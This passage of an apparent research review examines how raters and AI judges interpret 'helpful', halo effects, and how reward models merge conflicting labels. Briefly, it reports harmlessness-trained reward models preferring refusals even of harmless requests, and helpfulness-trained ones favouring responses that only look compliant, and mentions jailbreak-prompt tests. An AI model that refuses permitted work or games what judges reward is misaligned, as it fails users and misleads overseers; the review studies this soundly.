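Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, although they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They found the most errors in uncertain responses and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the fewest in uncertain responses and almost the most in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for responses that misrepresented something in the request, such as the article to be summarised. Crowdworkers marked this error in 8.5% of uncertain responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

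The researchers' percentages fit 14 factual errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 uncertain ones. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, so the assertive responses may not have contained more errors. But the crowdworkers' figures suggest that they contained less than a third as many errors as the uncertain ones, which is very unlikely. The researchers also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

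The counting method probably understates how often individual crowdworkers noticed errors. Hosking and colleagues seem to have counted an error as noticed only if most of the people who judged a response marked it, with ties counting as half. If four people each independently noticed 30% of the errors, this method would give a rate of only about 22%.

Complex language had less effect than assertive language. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex responses as in simple ones. But they overlooked repetition, marking it in 3.2% of complex responses, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

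An assertive tone could affect ratings of correctness through a halo effect, if it makes the whole response seem competent. It could also affect them more directly, because a reader has less reason to look up a claim stated without doubt. A reader is less likely to check "Caffeine leaves the body within an hour" than "I'm not sure, but I think caffeine leaves the body within an hour."

In one study, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The researchers point out that people may like assertive responses or may find good responses more assertive. The question's wording also makes the assertiveness result harder to interpret, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and hardly anyone would call a bad response persuasive.

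### Errors that an overall score hides

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 responses from the first experiment, and another group gave the responses overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The researchers found no effect from four kinds of error, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

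People may care more about facts than this suggests, because they can't penalise errors they don't notice. Those giving only an overall score probably notice even fewer errors than those looking for them. The analysis also relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, so it left out any they missed.

The models in these experiments, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, are very old, so their error rates can't be used to judge current chatbots. The crowdworkers' reaction to an assertive tone may have changed less, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with recent models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studied reliance on answers, which is related to rating their errors but not the same.

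More recent work supports the idea that an overall judgement hides errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, and people's labels followed the average of those judgements more closely than the strict rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained real errors. A summary with nine good sentences and one false one could pass because the rater liked most of it or missed the false sentence.

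Inattention can look like a halo effect, since someone who isn't reading may give every quality the same score. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple, visible attention check, even though the researchers had screened them and offered a bonus for passing. Inattention is less likely to explain the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers rated the misplaced response below the other one more than 97% of the time.

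### The reasons raters wrote

Raters who compared HelpSteer2 responses wrote about 100 words explaining each choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about some 6,600 of these explanations, such as whether an explanation discussed how polite the responses were. By the model's answers, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to the dataset's five labels, 5.9% mentioned style, and only 1.4% mentioned whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's way of writing.

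*HelpSteer2-Preference* treats the low figure for style as a sign that the guidance to focus on substance worked. The guidance told raters to consider instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. The explanations suggest that raters had learned these priorities and could apply them to particular responses. But the study had no comparison group without the guidance, and raters had already scored both responses on the five labels before they explained their choice, so those words were bound to be on their minds.

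"Style" also has a narrow meaning here, covering qualities such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, but not layout. The researchers counted comments about structure, which appeared in 13.5% of explanations, among the qualities close to the labels. In one sample explanation shown to raters, a response about photosynthesis wins partly because of its "style and formatting". So the 5.9% doesn't measure how often the look of a response mattered.

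Among the qualities grouped under correctness, raters discussed informativeness in 63.7% of explanations but truthfulness in only 16.0%. Most pairs may have contained no false claims worth mentioning, or raters may think of a correct response mainly as an informative one. The second explanation would bring correctness very close to one common meaning of "helpful" and help explain the correlation of 0.94.

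These percentages measure what raters mentioned in their explanations, not what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's argument about reasons and causes applies here too. Only 0.3% of explanations mentioned an authoritative tone, but a rater who prefers a response because it sounds confident may write that it was more accurate, and the language model will count that as a comment about substance.

### Whether AI judges keep the labels apart

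Language models now do some of this rating. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model built for rating text, with 18 kinds of edit, each of which damaged a particular quality. One summary said that Josh wanted a tablet and that, according to his friend Brian, other brands were better than Apple. An edited version said Apple was the best brand, which contradicted the conversation being summarized but was still good English.

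Edits of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, as they should have, but they also lowered its score for grammar by 2.78. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for coherence by 1.16, while reordering the sentences, which does damage coherence, lowered it by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at limiting the penalty to the relevant score. Telling the models to consider only the quality in question barely helped.

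In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of scores had correlations above 0.93, although the researchers had instructed the models not to mix the criteria. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't meaningfully tell the criteria apart. Like the HelpSteer correlation, this is weaker evidence than the editing experiment, because a better chatbot may write answers that really are more correct, more complete and better in style.

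In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models, including several versions of Claude, scored student essays on separate qualities. Good writers tend to do well on all of them, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate what each score should be, given the quality of the essay and the severity of the judge. If the differences between a judge's actual scores and these estimates rose and fell together across qualities, that was evidence of a halo effect.

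When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same two sets of English essays, the typical model showed less of this effect than either human rater. On one set, it had a halo correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An initial comparison had suggested that the models showed at least as much of the effect as trained human raters, but the models and the people had scored different essays in different languages.

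Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the measure depends heavily on how the researcher calculates it. The same human raters had halo correlations between 0 and 0.26 when analysed on their own. Asking six of the cheaper models for each score in a separate request cut the typical halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for cases where a model's verdict on one quality depends on which others it judges at the same time.

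Haldar and colleagues had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the news summaries, also one quality at a time. In the models' internal activity, they found that each quality had its own set of features that tracked the experts' scores, so the models seem to distinguish between the qualities internally. GPT-3.5 had confused qualities even when asked about one at a time, but the two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether newer models confuse qualities less when scoring.

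A judge can keep the labels apart and still apply one of them incorrectly. For fluency, both models disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The crowdworkers had done about as badly, at −0.39. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their instructions may be partly to blame, because they required text without formatting problems and every summary was entirely in lower case. The models may have lowered their scores for the missing capitals, which the experts had presumably ignored. Yet a simple statistical model trained on each judge's internal activity predicted the experts' fluency scores fairly well, with an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, so that activity contained information about fluency that the judges' own scores didn't reflect.

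Newer judges also have trouble with assertiveness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models on small edits to claims. The models detected when an edit made a claim broader, as when "most people" becomes "everyone", but largely missed when an edit made a claim more definite, as when "caffeine may keep you awake" becomes "caffeine will keep you awake". A judge that misses this second kind of change can't mark down a chatbot for stating claims with more certainty than its evidence supports.

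## What a reward model learns from the labels

A reward model learns to predict which response raters will choose, whatever they took "helpful" to mean. Its score measures helpfulness in a single sense only if all the raters understood the word the same way. Otherwise the score mixes several meanings, and how it combines them depends on the formula that turns choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

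Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, its reward, and that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends only on *d*, the reward of A minus the reward of B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, *d* is 0 and the chance of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises the chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change these probabilities.

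If a share *P* of raters choose A, reversing the formula gives the gap that fits their choices, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). Developers don't calculate this for each pair, since many pairs have only one rater. Instead, they adjust the reward model to make all the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones.

In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the RLHF textbook, Lambert lists what a reward model's single score has to cover, including honesty, tone, format, length and taste. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one number can represent a person's preferences under certain conditions. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for raters.

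### Two meanings in one score

Suppose A is the curt response to the student who can't sleep and B is the warm one. Suppose also that 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A 90% of the time, while the other 40% take it to mean supportive and choose A 20% of the time. Together they choose A 62% of the time (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%).

| Raters | Share of choices for A | Reward gap |
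|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" means informative | 90% | 2.20 |
| "Helpful" means supportive | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 62% | 0.49 |

The pooled gap of 0.49 suggests that A is slightly better, although one group thinks A is much better and the other thinks B is clearly better. It also differs from the size-weighted average of the two groups' gaps, which is 0.76, because the formula averages choices rather than rewards.

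The reward model's prediction is still accurate, since a rater picked at random will choose A 62% of the time. But the prediction doesn't measure helpfulness, because the question failed the test of measurement invariance.

Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't fix this. The margin of error on the gap would shrink from about ±0.40 with 100 raters to about ±0.04 with 10,000, but the estimate would approach 0.49, which still mixes two meanings of "helpful". Changing the proportions can reverse the result. If only 40% of raters took "helpful" to mean informative, A would win 48% of the time and B would get the higher reward, even though nobody had changed their mind about either response.

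A gap of 0.49 could also come from raters who share one definition and find the two responses about equally good, and the score alone doesn't show which is the case. *Diverging Preferences* reports that, in practice, reward models with a single score predict similar rewards whether raters agreed or not. This could happen if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, because a 62% majority is then recorded the same way as a unanimous verdict.

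Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as differences in how raters interpret the instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks each response by how often it would beat the others, averaged over all the raters, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

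For example, suppose a third response, C, gives the student the facts about caffeine along with a kind word. The informative group ranks the responses A, C, B, the supportive group ranks them C, B, A, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. C beats A 40% of the time and B every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores C highest, even though most raters prefer A to C. Many people would welcome that result, but without B among the responses, A would score highest.

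The rule also gives every choice the same weight, however much it matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information low, although leaving it out harms the poorer students far more than including it inconveniences the others. Similarly, users who badly need comfort count no more than an equal number who slightly prefer brevity.

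### Reward models trained on two labels

Preference datasets don't normally record how each rater understood "helpful", so researchers can't easily train a separate reward model for each meaning. They can train separate models for helpfulness and harm on Anthropic's 2022 data, because raters judged the two in separate tasks. But researchers often pool the two parts and train one reward model on both, without marking which label the rater was applying.

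Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part, and a third on both. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the pooled model for 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model gave the higher score to the response that raters had found more helpful 72.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the harmlessness model and 68.2% for the pooled model. The pooled model was between the other two on both tests, much as the pooled score was in the example.

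Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They trained six small language models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or both, using three random seeds each time, to produce 54 reward models. The three versions being compared always had the same starting model, so differences between them should come from the labels. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the correct response in some of the tests, where guessing would give 50%.

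| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a chatbot should refuse (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Requests it should answer (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Pairs where the worse response looks better (LLMBar, manual) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

The models trained on harmlessness seem to have learned to score refusals higher than answers. They nearly always did so even for the harmless requests in XSTest that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Few people would say that refusing such a request is less harmful than answering it.

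The models trained on helpfulness seem to have learned to favor responses that look helpful. The last test paired a response that follows the instruction with one that only appears to, and these models chose the wrong one about four times in five.

Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training made models more robust to such tricks, since models with that training did better on the last test. But those models also chose the worse response to most ordinary requests. A general tendency to give lower scores to responses that look helpful would explain both results.

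Pooling lowered scores much more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Averaged over all the helpfulness tests, the published figures are about 51% for the models trained on helpfulness and 50% for the pooled models. On the harmlessness tests, the average fell from about 71% for the models trained on harmlessness to 61% for the pooled models. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the pooled models got right only 57% to 62% of the items that at least one of the specialised models got right. The loss is smaller than this suggests, because the specialised models often gave opposite answers, so one of them was nearly always right and no single model could have agreed with both.

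They also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the internal units that responded most strongly to one label's data also responded strongly to the other's, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared units in the pooled models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, far more than switching off units specific to one label. Copying in the units' activity from the two specialised models tended to push harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this effect was close to zero on helpfulness tests.

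These models were small, and one of the two families was GPT-2, from 2019. Larger models might keep the labels apart better. Pooling two meanings of "helpful" could also cause a bigger or smaller problem than pooling two labels. Anthropic's raters mostly judged harm in conversations where they had tried to provoke the model, so a reward model can often infer from the prompt which label applies. It couldn't infer from the student's message whether the rater valued facts or comfort. But informative and supportive responses are much less opposed than answering a dangerous request and refusing it.

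### Four scores reduced to one choice

Even when a dataset has a separate score for each quality, developers may combine the scores before training. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various language models. GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how a popular version of the dataset reduces these scores to a single choice. The response with the highest score becomes "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected".

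Suppose one response to the student scores 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 3 for honesty and truthfulness, because it says confidently that caffeine leaves the body within an hour. Another scores 3 for instruction-following and 4 for the other three. If the overall score is a simple average, the first response scores higher, 4 to 3.75. The training record then marks the first response as better and omits that it was less truthful.

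*Helpful or Safe?* tests how much these choices depend on which qualities the scorer rewards. It rejudges 500 random pairs using three scores from existing reward models. Two are overall scores, one from Skywork-Reward-V2 and one from ArmoRM, which rates several qualities separately and combines them. The third is ArmoRM's score for safety alone.

| Score | Same choice as UltraFeedback | Opposite choice |
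|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, overall | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| ArmoRM, overall | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| ArmoRM, safety only | 45.2% | 54.8% |

The study concludes that UltraFeedback's choices reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, rather than quality in general. The 54.8% reversal rate is weaker support for this than it seems, because most everyday requests have little to do with safety, and a safety score that ranked their responses at random would reverse half the choices. The difference from 50% is statistically significant but small.

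The two overall scores reversed about a quarter of the choices, which may be more worrying because these scores are also meant to measure general quality. Some of these pairs may have been close, and any of the scorers could have been wrong. ArmoRM also isn't fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback.

GPT-4 produced the original scores and reward models produced the new ones, so no person rated any of these responses for the study. The results are therefore evidence of what happens when developers reduce several labels to one choice, but not of what lay raters mean by "helpful".

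### How far clear cases limit the harm

Different meanings of "helpful" matter less when one response is plainly better. If B were rude and false, the informative group might choose A 97% of the time and the supportive group 95%. The pooled rate would be 96.2% and the reward gap 3.23. The groups' own gaps would be 3.48 and 2.94, so the pooled score would describe both groups quite well. Ghafouri and colleagues, who otherwise criticize preference data, accept that raters probably have stable preferences in many tasks where the responses clearly differ in quality.

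They don't estimate how common such pairs are. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) provide related evidence by counting how often two labels favour different responses. They used human scores from the first HelpSteer dataset and GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, on responses to prompts from Anthropic's data.

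| Labels | Source of the scores | Both labels favour the same response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | HelpSteer raters | 97.3% |
| Helpfulness and coherence | HelpSteer raters | 93.3% |
| Helpfulness and complexity | HelpSteer raters | 79.8% |
| Helpfulness and verbosity | HelpSteer raters | 77.4% |
| Helpfulness and instruction-following | GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Helpfulness and honesty | GPT-4 | 81.9% |
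| Helpfulness and truthfulness | GPT-4 | 80.8% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reward models | 26.0% |

A HelpSteer rater who confused helpfulness with correctness would therefore rarely have picked a different response as the better one. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained language models on both labels at once. Even when correctness had nine times the weight of helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702. But they measured this with ArmoRM, whose scores for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.98, so when one score rose, the other would nearly always rise too.

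The 97.3% probably also overstates the agreement. The same person gave each response all its scores, so a halo effect could have made the labels agree. Tsoi and Dönmez also left out every pair in which the responses tied on either label. The count therefore omits pairs in which the responses are equally correct but one is kinder, where a rater's idea of "helpful" would matter most.

Labels can also conflict most of the time. For harmlessness, the two reward models agreed on 26% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. A developer who pooled those labels couldn't rely on clear cases to limit the effect of the conflicts.

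These figures all compare different labels, but the argument about clear cases concerns different meanings of one label. The agreement rate between OpenAI's raters gives a rough upper limit on how many pairs were clear cases. Leaving ties aside, two raters picked at random agree at least half the time even when people are divided over a pair. OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6% of the time overall, so they can't have been unanimous on more than about 45% of pairs. One response may have been plainly better in more pairs than that, because careless mistakes also cause disagreement.

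Clear cases may also become less common as language models improve. A good model seldom writes a rude or useless response, so the reward model mostly has to rank decent responses against each other. Some will be more informative and others more supportive, and their order will depend on how many raters took "helpful" to mean informative and how many took it to mean supportive.

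## How to test and improve the match between a label and its meaning

Preference data doesn't show how raters understood "helpful", so a developer who wants to know has to ask them more questions. The developer can repeat and reword questions to check whether a rater's answers are stable, but needs other tests to find out what the rater means by the label.

### Asking for the same judgement twice

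The simplest test is to show raters something they have already judged. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, asked people which of two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few choices this gap could be due to chance.

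These people didn't have to guess what a user wanted, because the questions were their own. They still changed nearly a third of their choices. Some of the changes may have been small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and counted a rater as inconsistent when two scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Their main analysis found inconsistency in 20% of these pairs, but a check with many more pairs found it in 55%, so the true rate is unclear. In 44 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

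The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference and gave a number only because the task required one. That seems plausible for a greeting, but PRISM participants often scored several responses side by side, so the same greeting might look better next to a bad reply than next to a good one.

A second test of stability is to compare a person's scores for two wordings of the same request. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in the dataset that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in different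 technical language.

One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. For example, one pair consists of a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and a question about where its chief executive went to college. Developers could also reword the label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They warn against comparing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", because the second phrase adds a criterion. HelpSteer's definition of correctness combines accuracy and completeness.

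### Changing the format of the question

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students scored each response from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined, and at another time chose the better response in each pair. Two students judged each pair in both formats.

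A student's scores and choices favoured the same response, or both showed no preference, 60% of the time. Two different students made the same choice 59% of the time. By this measure, students agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other. Weighted kappa was somewhat higher for students' agreement with themselves (0.50) than for their agreement with each other (0.40).

Dsouza and Kovatchev asked whether disagreement came mainly from the items, the raters or the format. If some items were hard to judge, students should have disagreed strongly about the same ones in both formats. The overlap was only 0.25, where 1 means the same items and roughly 0.11 is expected by chance. Changing the raters made an even bigger difference, as small language models disagreed with one another about almost entirely different items from the students, with an overlap below 0.07.

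The researchers concluded that the difficulty of an item depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But the students never repeated a task in the same format, so the study can't show whether their answers changed because of the format or would have changed anyway. The ChatGPT users changed many of their choices even though the format stayed the same. Also, with only two students per item, some strong disagreements must have happened by chance.

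### Inconsistent raters and verdicts about harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points, though both figures need qualification.

For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means scores within a theme were no more alike than scores across themes. They took this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

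But prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to range from harmless requests to clearly dangerous ones. One prompt asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful in their test of similar prompts. A rater who does so gives more varied ratings within the theme and therefore looks less consistent. The ratio may partly measure how carefully raters distinguish between mild and serious cases.

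The more consistent half of the raters gave scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Because every rater scored all the prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

To reach the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only that half changed 11. The 18.6% apparently combines the two, for 28 changes in total. Dividing the raters at random would also change some verdicts, and the analysis doesn't subtract those.

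Even so, the two halves differed in how harmful they found the prompts, so a developer who filters raters by consistency may also be choosing stricter raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

### Finding out what a rater means

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every consistency test. A developer who kept only consistent raters would keep both this rater and one who always reads the label as "supportive".

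Cognitive interviews can reveal this difference. The interviewer watches someone do the task, asks what they took the question to mean, and tries out further examples. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters but didn't do so themselves. Næss's interviews about truth showed that people asked to define a word may give a theory that has little to do with how they use it. It would probably work better to show a rater the curt and warm responses and ask how the losing one would have to change to win.

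Asking raters to paraphrase a response tests whether they understood it. If someone gives full marks for correctness to "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" and paraphrases it as "always take head injuries seriously", they have misread the sentence, and their score is weak evidence of what they mean by "correct". Paraphrasing takes much longer than clicking, so a developer could ask for it on only a small sample.

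Researchers can look for differences in what a label means without interviews, by comparing groups of raters. The usual method, differential item functioning analysis, matches people from two groups who give similar scores overall and checks whether they still differ on particular items. If matched raters in two countries agreed about most responses but one group found warm responses more helpful, "helpful" might mean different things to the two groups.

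In a related analysis of harm ratings, Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. Some traits also slightly changed how much weight raters gave to particular content, such as harm to children, where the weight varied with raters' politics. That could reflect a difference in values rather than in the meaning of "harmful", and only an interview could show which. The method also requires the developer to know which groups to compare, but people who read "helpful" as "supportive" may have no age, country or political view in common.

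A Rasch model can distinguish strict raters from erratic ones. It assumes that each score depends on how much of the quality the item has and how strict the rater is, and it estimates both. *VetScore* (2026) used one on ratings of how harmful claims in veterinary answers could be. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha 0.467), but the order of raters from lenient to strict was highly reproducible (reliability 0.99), so much of the disagreement came from steady differences in strictness. The model also identifies raters whose scores don't fit the general pattern. If such a rater gives the same scores again a week later, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause, and the developer should ask the rater what they think the label means.

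Developers could also ask raters to record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that most projects don't do this, so they have no record of which rule led to each rating. Even when asked, a rater may choose the score first and then find a rule to justify it.

### Detailed rules and what they cost

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experiment on replacing an abstract label with concrete criteria. The experiment randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech.

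| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference, and people who received it seem to have relied on their own views. HelpSteer's label definitions were short too, but its raters also had training and descriptions of each score. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with "helpful".

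The guidelines worked by telling people what to count as hate speech. High agreement shows that people could apply the designers' view, whether or not they shared it. A rule such as "prefer the response with more correct facts" would probably make nearly everyone choose the curt response to the student. The developer would then have consistent data but would no longer know how many people find the warm response more helpful.

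Whether that is a loss depends on whether raters are there to extend the developer's judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority. Röttger and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance whether they want one view or many. They add that written guidelines at least make the chosen view visible, so others can challenge it. One version of *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI can replace human raters, fails an AI if it makes ratings much more consistent than people's, because this hides the variation among people.

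Concrete-sounding labels aren't always easier to apply. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two sets of labels for 50 synthetic examples. Kappa was 0.777 for helpfulness, 0.622 for factual accuracy and 0.506 for response length, where it was hard to separate "just right" from "too brief". Disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether an omission counted as a factual error, such as when an answer named only two of four capitals. The examples covered set levels of quality from excellent to poor, which may have made helpfulness unusually easy to judge.

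Another approach is to ask several narrow questions and combine the answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a hate speech scale with separate items on whether a comment insults, humiliates or dehumanises people. A similar scale for "helpful" could ask whether a response explains the problem, offers a step to take and comforts the user. No study seems to have compared such a scale with simply asking whether a response is helpful.

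*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with scores for separate criteria, but it measured how well AI raters agreed with people, not how well people agreed with each other. Adding examples and context tended to raise agreement. On one essay task, these and other changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about ideas from 0.47 to 0.55 but didn't improve Llama's. More complex criteria tended to lower agreement.

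### Checkboxes, uncertainty and context

Checkboxes for specific faults, like those in HelpSteer3, give raters less to interpret, but people may leave boxes empty without considering them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 people the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, then randomly assigned them to one of five screen layouts for labelling tweets. When both labels were on one screen and people could tick either or both, they marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. When each label had its own screen, they marked 28.2% to 33.5% as hate speech and 54.4% to 59.0% as offensive, depending on the layout. Separate yes-or-no questions about each fault might therefore catch more problems than a list of boxes. No study seems to compare either format with a plain "helpful" score.

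An "I cannot tell" option lets raters avoid inventing a preference. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that an "unsure" option identifies difficult items and doesn't encourage people to make less effort. That study concerns images of digits, and there doesn't seem to be an equivalent test for helpfulness. The option won't reveal raters who are confident in a meaning that the label's designers didn't intend.

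The value of an "I cannot tell" option also depends on what developers do with the answers. Wang and colleagues removed a pair of responses from HelpSteer3 if any rater said neither was valid. If developers treated "I cannot tell" the same way, they would remove the cases where the label was hardest to apply.

For the sleepless student, the most useful addition might be a fact about what the student wants. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding questions and answers about the user. For "Is coffee good for you?", a rater might learn that the user has high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair of responses. When raters saw the context for responses written without it, the average share who agreed with the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the models compared, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

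People with context also cited surface qualities such as style less often as reasons for their choices. But before choosing, they had to complete a checklist of whether each response met each of the user's requirements. The other group had no checklist, so either the context or the checklist could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would give both groups a checklist.

### Training raters and measuring outcomes

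There is little direct evidence on whether training raters helps. The fifteen raters in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) had a 30-minute training session, detailed criteria and a model answer worth full marks. Pairs of raters still gave the same score out of 5 only 52.2% of the time, and agreed more about poor responses than good ones. The training may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group using a plain label for comparison. HelpSteer3 used specialists, such as people with software experience for questions about code, but also had no comparison group. Specialists can recognise errors that other people miss, but they may not interpret "helpful" as the instructions intend.

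Developers can sometimes measure what happens to users instead of asking raters whether a reply is "helpful". Balepur and colleagues did this with plans for solving problems and found that the plan people preferred was often not the one that helped them more. For advice on sleep, a developer could ask users the next morning how long they took to fall asleep. That would be a good test of whether the advice helped them fall asleep, but it would miss any comfort they took from a kind reply.

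### A study that would test the labels directly

Nobody seems to have asked people to rate the same texts under different labels while also varying the texts' defects and the complexity of their grammar. Researchers could start with 40 short statements and write each in eight versions, combining four kinds of content with either simple or complex grammar.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
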